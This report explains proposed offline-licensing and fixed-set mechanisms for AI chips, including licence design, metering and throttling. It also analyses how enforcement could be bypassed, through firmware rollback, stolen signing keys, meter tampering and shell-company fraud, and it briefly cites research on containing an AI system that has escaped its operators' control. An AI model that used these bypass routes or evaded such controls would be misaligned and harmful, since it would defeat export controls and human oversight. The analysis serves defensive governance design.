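# Offline licensing and fixed-set limits for AI chips, and what happens when their enforcement is bypassed

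## What the two schemes are for and the parts they rely on

Offline licensing and the fixed set are two proposals for building limits on use into AI accelerators (AI chips), the processors, mostly data-centre GPUs, used to train and run AI models. Under offline licensing, a chip works at full capability only while it holds a valid licence, which is a small file signed by some authority that permits a set amount of use. Under a fixed set, chips exchange data at full speed only with other members of a pre-authorised group, or pod, and slowly with everything outside it. Advocates of both schemes mainly want to enforce export controls, and secondarily to limit large AI training runs. For either purpose, the restricted party owns and houses the chips and can take them apart, so the value of each scheme depends on how hard it would be to bypass.

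### What export controls miss

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls apply at the point of sale, when the exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, a list of barred organisations kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and obtains an export licence if the rules require one. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who had AI chips after export or what the holders did with them.

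In one smuggling case in the working paper, a reseller supplied 2,400 chips to a Malaysian shell company that the smuggler had created for the purpose. The chips stayed in a data centre there long enough to satisfy inspectors, and then the smuggler sent them to China. Such a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but it can take investigators years to expose.

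Theft has the same result without any paperwork. Another gap exists regardless of who holds the chips, because a buyer can combine them. A rule based on the performance of a single chip does little to limit how many chips someone later connects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the ability to stop restricted parties from pooling lower-performance chips among the capabilities that export controls assume but do not provide.

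### What each scheme would add

The licensing scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) is meant to counter diversion by making stolen or smuggled chips useless without a valid licence. A chip is off by default, so the authority can disable it by issuing no more licences, without having to find it or send it a shut-down command. When its last licence runs out, the chip halts in Petrie's design, or falls to 1 per cent of its computing performance in the version from the research organisation RAND that Ansari summarises. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the licence file itself and needs no permanent network connection. The owner of an air-gapped cluster, one with no link to the outside, could apply for licences by email.

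A regulator can also stop licensing chips that a random inspection finds missing, or withhold licences more broadly if it is alarmed by what a new AI model can do. CNAS's working paper adds that an authority can use licences to make owners keep their chips up to date, so that fixes for newly found security holes are installed.

A fixed set instead limits how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of what a developer uses to train a frontier system. Those chips have to share intermediate results throughout the run over the links between them (the interconnect), and if the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Restricting the links between pods is meant to leave each pod able to run models or train smaller ones, while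 preventing many pods from being combined into a frontier cluster. Training methods that need less communication threaten this. In a variant called the adjustable cap, an authority can later change how many chips may connect, or how fast.

A smuggled pod would therefore keep working for the smuggler, so a fixed set does little to prevent diversion itself. A licence alone doesn't limit how many licensed chips an owner can connect. Someone choosing between the two schemes should first decide whether they are worried about diversion or about the number of chips connected together, though one chip could in principle carry both.

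### Where the proposals came from

With its interim rule of 25 October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested comments, including proposals for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large "dual-use" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military applications. CNAS's working paper quotes the incentive BIS offered, which was that chips with such features could be exempted from the controls. One idea that Ansari traces to the request was already a form of fixed set, with communication outside a pre-authorised pod kept below 1 gigabyte per second. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024.

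Two documents from January 2024 framed the later discussion. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, appeared on 8 January. It mainly proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip from operating unless its software was up to date and, where the rules required an "operating licence", that licence was current. A RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the fixed set under that name and divided licensing into a licence, a meter that counts use, and a throttling action for when the licence runs out. The 2025 report, which Kulp co-wrote with O'Gara, restates both designs and draws on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

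A bypass does more harm if the lock was the reason a chip was exempted from export controls. CNAS's January report suggests first using an early version of the licence as an extra precaution on exports that are going ahead anyway to places with a high risk of diversion. If the lock fails there, the exporting government is roughly where it would have been without it. But the report also suggests rewarding chip firms for better security with easier access to export markets, including lower-risk customers in China. In that case, the buyer would not have had the chip without the lock, so a bypass gives them what the control was meant to withhold. The second use therefore needs much stronger evidence that the lock will hold, even if the hardware is identical.

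### The parts both schemes rely on

Most of the machinery is ordinary. Phones, PCs and servers already contain versions of it.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. In a firmware-based scheme, it also checks the licence or the pod's membership, so anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the check. The chip therefore needs to tell its maker's firmware from anybody else's, usually by checking a public-key signature. The maker signs the firmware file with a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't produce a new one, and verification fails if the file is altered. A licence works the same way, but with the regulator's key instead of the maker's. The chip holds only public keys for these checks, so reading them doesn't help an attacker. But an attacker who replaced one with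 their own could sign firmware or licences that the chip would accept, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want the licensing authority's public key stored in memory that nobody can modify.

Secure boot performs this check when the chip starts up. If the firmware's signature fails, the chip does not boot. The first check relies on the root of trust, a small part of the chip that nothing earlier can verify and that every other security check assumes is correct. On the H100, the root of trust rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, as Ansari reports from RAND's description. A flaw in the root of trust undermines everything that depends on it, even if the signatures are sound.

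Signatures don't expire, so firmware that predates the licensing scheme or a bug fix still carries a valid one. Rollback protection stops the chip from starting with firmware older than a minimum version, which it stores in a counter that can only rise. One way to build such a counter is with one-time fuses (eFuses), which a chip can blow but never restore. Petrie suggests also using spare fuses to record used licences, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits for this. That may be enough to count rare events, but it is far too few to count arithmetic operations, so a meter for those needs some other protected memory.

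Attestation sends signatures in the other direction. The chip uses its own private key to sign a report about its identity and state, such as its firmware version. The maker records the matching public key, so a remote regulator can verify that the report came from that particular chip. Petrie would use this to confirm that owners had raised the rollback counter after an update. But the chip must now hold a secret, and anyone who extracts the private key can sign reports that describe a modified chip as untouched, or run the protocol on a different chip.

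Petrie infers that Nvidia's H100 already has the features most important for a firmware-only version of offline licensing, because Nvidia's product brief for the chip mentions secure boot, rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a short public document and leaves open how much protected memory is free for recording licences. Petrie also acknowledges that such a system would be open to physical attack without hardware changes.

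### When the owner is the attacker

Security features on a data-centre chip normally serve the people who own or rent it. Nvidia designed the H100's for cloud computing, where several customers share machines that belong to someone else. RAND, quoted by Ansari, judges that these features do not protect the operation of the GPU itself against physical attack. Licensing and fixed sets instead restrict the people who own or rent the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues describe a threat model in which the users themselves may be the attackers. A user has physical access to the chip for as long as they like, and can cut its power or buy more of the same chip to practise on. In this literature, "adversary" means anyone trying to get round the mechanism. CNAS points out in its January report that this could be a company evading a regulation, not an enemy in any wider sense.

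This has some precedent. Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and many multiplayer video games rely on a security module in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. CNAS offers both as evidence that the technology exists, and in both the lock restrains the person who owns the device. They are weaker evidence of how well such a lock would hold on an AI chip, because a cheating player gains very little compared with a government or AI developer that gains an unrestricted training cluster. Much of the research on physical protection also concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any sealed enclosure around it has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

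How much protection is enough depends on what the attacker will spend and whether the attacker minds getting caught. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings on that basis, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt them:

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. An established company under its own country's laws would usually belong here.
- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid detection. A state that has signed an agreement and wants others to believe it is complying would fit.
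- In an *openly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out, as might be true of a government that has obtained smuggled chips and admits no inspectors.

(The examples are illustrations and not part of the definitions.)

These settings determine which kind of physical protection is worth paying for. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that it has been attacked. Tamper-proofing means preventing the attack, which O'Gara and colleagues define as making tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. According to CNAS, tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. That seems right for the covert setting, where the attacker has something to lose if the tampering is discovered. In the open setting, evidence of tampering doesn't deter the attacker, so the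 mechanism has to stop the attack or make it too expensive to repeat over thousands of chips.

Conditions can also change after the sale. A buyer who follows the rules to keep receiving shipments has much less incentive to do so if shipments stop for an unrelated reason, and the chips already delivered will have only the protection built into them at the factory.

### How close either scheme is to existing

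Both schemes remain proposals. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step engineering measure of maturity. "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means that a functional prototype or production system exists. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means that engineering work remains but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" (2 to 3) covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts with no clear route to implementation. The ratings that bear on the two schemes are these:

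| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Licensing that the hardware itself enforces | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attestation that builds on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |
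| Limits on cluster size through external infrastructure | Near-term |

The fixed set therefore gets the lowest rating on the scale when it is built into the chip. One reason is that no chip with such a restriction exists. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth threshold would prevent frontier training without restricting legitimate high-performance computing, and engineers don't know what to build without that number. External limits are rated as near-term, but they are less helpful for export controls than this rating makes them look, because a smuggler can leave behind any equipment outside the chip.

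Ansari based the ratings on published literature, chose the more conservative rating where sources disagreed, and did no testing. The ratings would not reflect unpublished work inside chip companies. They measure how far development has come, not how well a finished mechanism would resist attack.

Petrie expected licensing much sooner, with a firmware proof of concept in about three months, a sturdier version in six, and deployment within a year, even to chips already sold. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Petrie was estimating the time to write and ship a licence check on chips with common security features, and expected a hardware version with better protection to take two to four years. CNAS also expected the licensing functions to need only moderate development. It thought the hard part was making chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof, which it estimated would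 take leading firms between 18 months and four years. More than 18 months had passed by the time of Ansari's review, but that doesn't refute the estimate, which assumed that the leading firms would take on the work.

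## Designing an offline licence

An offline licence works much like prepaid phone credit. The chip counts down its allowance as it works, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until its owner loads another licence.

A chip that switches off when its credit runs out doesn't depend on receiving a stop command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such a command. Blocking a renewal gains the owner nothing, because the chip would then run out of credit. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this design a dead man's switch, after the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot comes off it.

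### From boot to halt

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a deliberately minimal version. The sample licence allows one particular chip 10^15 clock cycles, a cycle being one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. The file contains that number, the chip's device ID, a licence ID and the regulator's signature. The chip then goes through these steps:

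1. It boots, and secure boot confirms that the firmware comes from the maker.
2. It searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a licence that passes four checks.
3. If it finds none, it reports an error, requests a licence and performs no computation until a valid one arrives.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter. From here the chip works normally.
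5. It subtracts clock cycles from the meter as they pass. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

Each check in step 2 blocks a different way of getting free use. The device ID in the file must match the chip's, or an owner could load one licence onto thousands of chips. Owners must be able to read the chip's ID to apply for a licence, but must not be able to change it. If a chip lacks a suitable ID, the firmware could generate a random one and keep it in protected memory.

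The licence ID has to be higher than any the chip has already used, which stops the owner from loading the same file again. The chip can then store just the highest ID instead of a list of every used licence. This also means that licences only work in order, so an owner who loads number 8 before number 7 can no longer use number 7.

The allowance has to be reasonable. Petrie's example of an unreasonable one is a negative number, so this is mostly routine input checking, but a designer could also use the check to cap the allowance. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed AI agents, has the accelerator itself enforce a maximum that no licence can exceed. Even a correctly signed licence for a century of use would then grant no more than that maximum.

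Finally, the signature has to match both the file and the regulator's public key. Without this check, an owner could edit the file to pass all the others. Petrie's 2024 design stores the public key in the firmware, where the maker's signature protects it from alteration. The 2025 design, which is for new chips, wires the key into the circuit. A key in firmware is easy to replace if the regulator's private key leaks or a different body takes over, but whoever signs the firmware can also decide whose licences the chip accepts. Wiring the key into the circuit takes that power away from the maker, but nobody can replace the key later. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one leak affects only some of them.

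The order of the two actions in step 4 favours the regulator. If something interrupts the chip between them, the owner loses a licence, but the record of its use survives. Step 5 requires the designer to decide how often the chip compares its meter with the allowance. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes tying that comparison to operations that the chip must perform constantly and that are hard to disable.

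### What the meter counts

RAND's researchers listed many quantities that a meter could count, and O'Gara and colleagues note that modern GPUs already track many of them. Four illustrate the choice:

| Quantity | What it follows | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Time in use | Every AI chip can count them, and rules based on time are simple | Idle time can use up the allowance, and all kinds of work count alike |
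| Arithmetic operations | The matrix multiplications in training and inference | Rules on large training runs use the same unit | The meter must cover both floating-point and integer arithmetic |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | It captures work that arithmetic counts represent poorly | Generating text moves a lot of data for each calculation, so it uses up the allowance faster than other work |
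| Energy | How hard the whole chip is working | One measurement covers every kind of work | More efficient chips do more computing with the same energy |

Petrie chose clock cycles because the aim was to enable or disable a chip, not to control what it does. The 2024 paper adds that a chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect interference with one. Clock cycles seem the right choice against smuggling, because any use of a smuggled chip is unwelcome, whatever the type of work.

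It fits less well if the aim is to limit training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose offline licensing as one part of a "pause button" for large training runs. They define the threshold in arithmetic operations, with 10^25 as one example of a starting ceiling. They accept that memory speed also affects what a cluster can train, but consider measures based on it too complex and variable to trigger a pause. A licence in clock cycles can only enforce such a threshold roughly, by assuming that the chip does the maximum possible work in every cycle. A licence in operations matches the threshold more closely, but the regulator still couldn't tell whether an owner spent the allowance of 10,000 chips on one large run or on hundreds of small ones. To control that, the regulator would have to license the run itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled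 Guarantees for AI Compute* includes this option, in which a chip could require a signature for one specific training run.

Some of the counters that an offline licence would need already exist. According to the RAND analysis that Ansari summarises, the H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power consumption, and designers could add logic that compares these counts with limits set by a licence. But chip makers built the counters for debugging and performance tuning. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a user can control and reset them directly, whereas a licensing meter should reset only under permitted conditions, such as a renewal. Ansari also describes a more ambitious design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all the chip's instructions and data transfers.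 This would let the meter avoid counting the same operation twice.

A chip could also meter several quantities at once. If the clock showed a busy week and the memory counter showed almost no traffic, one of the meters would be wrong. Petrie's 2024 paper argues that such a comparison is only useful if a mismatch triggers a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. That penalty would also affect honest owners whenever a sensor failed, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms would regularly interrupt work. Designers would therefore need to set the tolerance for mismatches as carefully as they design the meters.

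### A stored record or a fresh request

Step 4 requires the chip to keep a record of the licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for that record because an outsider can usually write to it. Signing the record prevents the owner from forging a new one, but the owner can still restore a copy made before the licence was used, and its signature will be valid.

A better record is a counter that can only increase, like the one used for rollback protection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each licence the chip activates, though existing chips may have few spare fuses.

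Petrie's alternative needs no long-term record. Each time the chip boots, it generates a request containing a new random number, or nonce. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs a licence for that nonce, and the chip accepts no other licence. An old licence won't work because it was signed for a different nonce. This depends on the nonces not repeating, which is very unlikely if the random number generator works properly. Petrie puts the chance that a 128-bit nonce matches one from 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10^-25.

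Fresh requests also make licences harder to hoard, since the owner cannot collect them in advance for requests the chip has not yet made. But every restart now depends on the regulator. After a power cut, a data centre would need an answer for every chip before it could resume work, and its own connection might be down. The regulator could shorten the wait by having a server automatically sign requests from owners it has already approved, but it would then have to keep a signing system running constantly.

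New chips could combine the two methods. Petrie's 2025 paper describes a nonce made from a permanent ID and a stored counter, which needs no random number generator. The counter uses up one antifuse bit (a bit that can be set only once) for each licence, so daily licences over five years would take about 2,000 bits. The shortage of bits is a problem for retrofitting existing chips, since the designer of a new chip can include more.

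Whichever method the chip uses, it loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. Petrie accepts this loss in both designs because saving the balance would need memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues consider how a chip could save its balance. Writing to flash after every operation would be far too slow and would wear the memory out. Instead, the chip could save its count once an hour and carry a capacitor with enough charge to save it again when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could add a fixed amount to its recorded use at every boot to cover whatever it failed to save. Designers would also have to allow for an owner who deliberately times when to cut the power.

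### How long a licence should last

A licence for N clock cycles on a chip running at f cycles per second lasts N/f seconds. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, at 1,410 MHz. At that speed, a licence for 10^15 cycles lasts about 709,000 seconds, or 8.2 days. On a chip running at 1.7 GHz, the same licence lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, and the chip would need about 270 of them to run continuously for five years.

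If each licence uses up one fuse bit, the number of free bits sets a minimum duration for each licence. To cover five years, each licence has to last about 18 days with 100 bits, or six months with 10 bits.

| Time per licence | Clock cycles at 1.7 GHz | Licences (and fuse bits) for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | about 1,830 |
| 6.8 days | 10^15 | about 270 |
| 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 | 100 |
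| 6 months | 2.7 × 10^16 | 10 |

These figures assume that the chip never loses power. Each restart discards the rest of the current licence and uses another bit, so a chip with 100 bits that restarts once a week would run out in 100 weeks, even if each licence could have lasted 18 days. It could then accept no more licences and would be useless even to an honest owner. Longer licences wouldn't help. To avoid this problem on existing chips, a designer would need fresh requests or some protected way of saving the balance.

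The duration also determines how quickly an authority can stop a chip by withholding its next licence. With 18-day licences, a chip can run for up to 18 more days, and the average across a large fleet with evenly spread renewal dates is nine. For 100,000 chips, that is 900,000 chip-days of computing after the authority has decided to stop them. If every chip also holds one spare licence, which Petrie's 2024 design allows so that renewals don't interrupt work, the average rises to about 27 days.

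A licence in Petrie's 2024 design is measured in clock cycles, so it runs down only while the chip is running, and an unused one remains good indefinitely. An owner who expected trouble could save up licences. To make this harder, the regulator could require attestation that the chip had used its earlier licences before issuing more. The licence could also carry an expiry date, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes among the possible contents of the file. *Resourced Authority* likewise combines a usage budget with a time window.

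Enforcing an expiry date requires a clock that stays accurate even if the chip is unplugged for a month. According to O'Gara and colleagues, such a clock would have to correct for changes in temperature and resist attempts to slow it down. It would also need its own power source, perhaps a battery inside a protected enclosure. A firmware update could not provide all of these features.

If a licence is very short, a broken connection could shut down a law-abiding data centre. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that an owner has time to restore contact by another route. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size open. Given the arithmetic above, a few days to two or three weeks looks defensible for routine use. An authority that wanted to be able to stop a dangerous training run within hours would need a different arrangement.

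### Halting or slowing

When the allowance reaches zero, Petrie's chip halts, though the part that receives and checks a new licence has to keep working. O'Gara and colleagues allow for milder restrictions, where a chip could lose only one capability, such as fast memory transfers, or keep all of them at a reduced level.

Ma and Forzani's July 2026 paper is the most detailed look at how a chip might slow itself down. Their main concern is an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. They propose restricting the chip's internal memory by degrees while it runs, arguing that shutting down the whole chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They tested this in a simulator set up to resemble an A100, using the main calculations of language-model inference. These fall into two phases: *prefill*, in which a model processes the whole prompt, and *decode*, in which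 it generates the answer piece by piece.

The four controls they selected act on the L2 cache, which all the chip's cores use, and on the smaller "shared memory" inside each core. The table gives the speed loss at the strongest setting, which cuts the resource to an eighth or makes the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Less usable L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
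| Longer delay in the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

Each control needs little extra hardware, at most around 10,000 one-bit storage elements, and takes effect quickly. Reducing the usable cache took the longest to settle in the prefill tests, about 80,000 clock cycles, because old data stayed in the closed part of the cache until new data replaced it. Ma and Forzani give this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz take about 57 microseconds.

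An 80 per cent cut is not much for a licence meant to stop smuggling. The smuggler in the Malaysian case, with 2,400 chips, would still have the equivalent of 480. Under the version in RAND's analysis, where an unlicensed chip keeps 1 per cent of its performance, the same chips would be equivalent to 24. Combining controls doesn't easily close this gap, because most pairs restrict the same bottleneck and together slow the chip less than their separate effects would suggest. A few pairs reinforce each other, such as a smaller L2 cache and slower main memory during prefill.

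A licensing authority might do better to slow the clock of the chip's internal network. Slowing it to an eighth of its normal rate reduced speed by 87 per cent in prefill and 59 per cent in decode. Ma and Forzani rejected clock controls because they affect all kinds of work, but that is no disadvantage if the whole chip is unlicensed. GPUs can also normally change their clock speeds already.

The results come from simulations of inference, so the effect on training has not been measured. The paper also assumes that no attacker can alter the chip's hardware, even with physical access. That simplification is reasonable when the attacker is a rogue AI model, but when smugglers have the chip, it excludes physical tampering, which is the hardest part of the problem.

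Gradual slowing may be more useful for honest owners whose renewal is late. A company answering customers' queries could continue at reduced speed while it renewed its licence. Slowing would help less with a large training run, because the chips work in step and one slow chip delays the others. A licence file could specify a performance level as easily as an allowance.

### Who signs, and how licences reach an isolated data centre

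CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. Petrie (2024) argues that chip makers should probably not decide on renewals, since they have a conflict of interest (for example, refusing a customer is bad publicity). They could still distribute the licence files from their existing servers once the regulator has signed them, which would spare the regulator most of the technical work.

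For export controls, the signature of the exporting government may be enough. An international agreement is harder, because a government that signs licences can switch off other countries' chips by withholding its signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sets out several options: the chip could accept a licence from any one of several governments, or require signatures from all or a majority of them. If any one signature is enough, each government can license its own companies even if the others object. If every government must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by doing nothing. A majority rule, or the two-thirds that Petrie mentions as an example, avoids both problems but leaves a minority dependent on the rest.

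Splitting the signature also makes theft harder, because a thief would need several keys. If the authority instead lost every copy of its private key, no chip could renew, and each would stop permanently when its credit ran out. To prevent this, Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.

A cluster of 100,000 chips with 6.8-day licences would need nearly 15,000 new licence files a day. A computer could sign that many, but officials could not review each one, so in practice the authority would decide about the owner and leave the signing to a machine. The authority could ask applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on further conditions, such as chips reporting their location or activity.

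An air-gapped data centre can take part in the licensing scheme, but how easily depends on the method of recording licences. With a stored record, the owner collects the device IDs once and sends them in by email or through a web portal. The licences come back as a batch, which someone can carry into the building on a drive. With fresh requests, someone has to carry requests out and licences in at every renewal and after every restart, so a site that relied on a weekly courier could lose days of operation after a brief power failure. The stored record is more convenient here, but the owner could keep using licences from the batch after the authority had stopped issuing them.

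### What makers have built

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware version would take one year, a period that ended in 2025, and that a hardware version would take two to four years, or until 2028 at the latest. The firmware estimate was rough because the details of the chips' architecture were not public. It was based partly on the reasoning that a licence check should be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its GPUs in 2021, because a licence check does not need to distinguish between kinds of work.

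Even after the firmware was written, chips already sold would have run without restriction until their owners installed it. Where the law could not compel owners to install it, Petrie suggested making installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases or of keeping the warranty.

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani still described such enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. They took that judgement from recent feasibility reviews, so it adds little independent evidence to Ansari's findings from April. Neither paper rules out an unannounced prototype inside a chip company.

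Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips. It shows that a large manufacturer can sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence, and that customers will accept this. But an export-control licence would have to govern the whole chip. Intel's customers also have much less incentive to cheat, because they can buy access to the locked functions, while a barred buyer of AI chips has no legal way to get a licence.

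## What fails when offline licensing is bypassed

An AI chip leaves the factory with all the circuits, memory and firmware it needs to compute. An offline licence is only a short signed file that the chip checks before it works, so a chip with the check removed still has everything it needs. The chip's owner already has the computing power in their building, whereas a cloud subscriber who tampers with the login program on their own laptop gains little, because the provider's server still withholds the service.

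Offline licensing has no backup once it is bypassed. If a chip works without licences, the authority can't restrict it by withholding them, and because the chip is offline, it doesn't report that anything has changed. The parts of the scheme also can't compensate for each other's failures, so even a perfect signature check doesn't help if the meter has stopped counting.

### Firmware and its older versions

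If the scheme runs in firmware, an owner who could load different firmware would defeat all of it, because the same code compares licence numbers, reads the meter and halts the chip. Secure boot is the standard defence. Petrie rates firmware verification and rollback protection as highly important, and duplicate meters and tamper evidence as only moderately important. These ratings fit a design that largely lacks a defence against physical attack.

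Secure boot doesn't help if the maker has signed flawed firmware. Suppose release 6 lets an owner skip the licence check and release 7 fixes this. A chip that installs release 7 and raises its minimum version to 7 can never load release 6. But a chip last updated at release 5 still has a minimum of 5. Release 6 has a valid signature and a high enough version number, and the maker can't revoke the signature remotely, so the owner can install it on that chip years after the maker withdrew it.

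An owner who installs the fix but leaves the minimum at 5 can go back to release 6, so the authority needs attestation that the minimum has risen.

CNAS proposes making licences conditional on up-to-date firmware, but this works only on owners who still need licences. With 18-day licences and no spare licences, they would have to install the fix on each chip within 18 days or the chip would stop. An owner who has already used the flaw doesn't need another licence, so the condition has no effect on them. It therefore matters a lot who finds the flaw first. Petrie wants auditors and researchers with no ties to the chip maker to test the design, because the maker also wants to keep costs low and avoid disrupting its customers.

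The rollback counter can fail too. If an attacker could lower it, every old release would work again, including those from before licensing existed.

### The licence record, the device ID and the meter

An owner who can erase the record of used licences, or restore an earlier copy of it, can reuse one licence for the chip's whole life. One defence is a counter that can only increase. Such a counter can be built from antifuses, but Petrie notes that writing to them needs a high-voltage source outside the protected circuit, which an attacker might disable. A careful design would therefore confirm that the chip had recorded the licence before adding any allowance. Another defence is to have the chip put a new random number in each licence request. These numbers must not repeat, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

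If the protection on the device ID fails, one licence can serve thousands of chips while the customer appears to the authority to have only one. Fresh requests avoid this problem because each licence is issued for one request from one chip.

Petrie's 2025 design stores no secret in the chip's main security circuits, so that there is none to extract, but this also means that nothing in a license request proves which chip made it. An owner with approval for 1,000 chips could presumably submit requests from smuggled chips while some of the approved ones stood idle. To prevent this, each chip would have to sign its requests with its own private key, which designers would then have to protect.

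The scheme can also fail when the chip works as designed because, as Petrie points out, a smuggler could apply for licences under false pretences. The Malaysian shell company in CNAS's smuggling case satisfied inspectors, so it might well have obtained licences too. The smuggler could then have sent the licence files to China with the chips, since the chip checks the file, not its location. Licensing would still have helped once investigators discovered the fraud, because the authority could have stopped issuing licences without recovering the chips.

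A meter that undercounts makes each licence last longer, and one that stops counting makes it last indefinitely. Comparing several meters makes tampering harder. An owner might also avoid the meter by running work on circuits that the licence check doesn't control. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure several checks cover every path for computation and data. The authority might notice that an owner with a faulty meter was ordering unusually few licences, but the owner could hide this by ordering the normal number and leaving some unused.

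### The halting action

All these parts lead to a single action, halting or slowing the chip. If that action fails, the chip can keep working even after it correctly records that its allowance has run out.

The published defences are least detailed for the step where the chip halts or throttles itself. Petrie's 2024 paper says only that they will depend on how the chip halts. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research into how attackers could bypass throttling on current chips and how chips could resist this.

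Petrie's 2025 design, the most developed answer, replaces the single halting action with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block checks its own licences, keeps its own allowance and performs a small task the chip needs, such as routing data or carrying out part of an addition. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. If it runs out, the block stops performing its task and the chip's results are wrong. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

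Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, but fitting them in could complicate the chip's physical design.

This would make tampering with individual chips much harder, but the design has not been built, and a flaw shared by all the blocks would defeat them all. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block that rely on different cryptography, or on none. Extra blocks also don't protect against a stolen signing key if they all accept licences signed with it.

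### The two signing keys

Anyone who obtains the authority's private key can issue unlimited licences. The chips then work as designed, and an inspector who opened one would find no sign of tampering. Breaking the signature algorithm, perhaps with a quantum computer, would have the same result without anyone stealing the key.

The authority may have the best chance of noticing a bypass if it compares its own records with the chips' reports. Petrie proposes attestation of used licences to counter stockpiling. This could also reveal a licence that the authority never issued, if the owner still submits reports.

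Besides splitting the signature among several signers, an authority can keep its key in a hardware security module, a hardened device that signs files without releasing the key. If a key leaks anyway, Petrie's separate keys for each batch limit the damage. With a million chips in 20 equal batches, one leaked key would unlock 50,000 of them. But this helps only if the keys are stored separately, because a thief who gets into a vault holding all 20 can unlock the whole million.

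Replacing a leaked key has the same problem as fixing a flaw. Even if the public key is in firmware, an owner with forged licences has no reason to install an update that replaces the key. On a chip with the key wired in, forged licences will work for the rest of the chip's life.

In a firmware-based design, the manufacturer's key is even more dangerous. Whoever holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check or that accepts licences issued by someone else, and can give it a version number high enough to pass rollback protection. Petrie notes that an employee of the manufacturer could introduce a backdoor or produce a modified version without stealing the key.

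Requiring ten governments to sign every licence achieves little if one company can use its key to remove the check. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the multi-party rule to updates, so that chips would reject any change to the mechanism unless several international parties had approved it. Petrie's 2025 design takes the licence check out of firmware. An attacker would then have to interfere with the chip's design or manufacture, so Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

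### How many chips each failure affects

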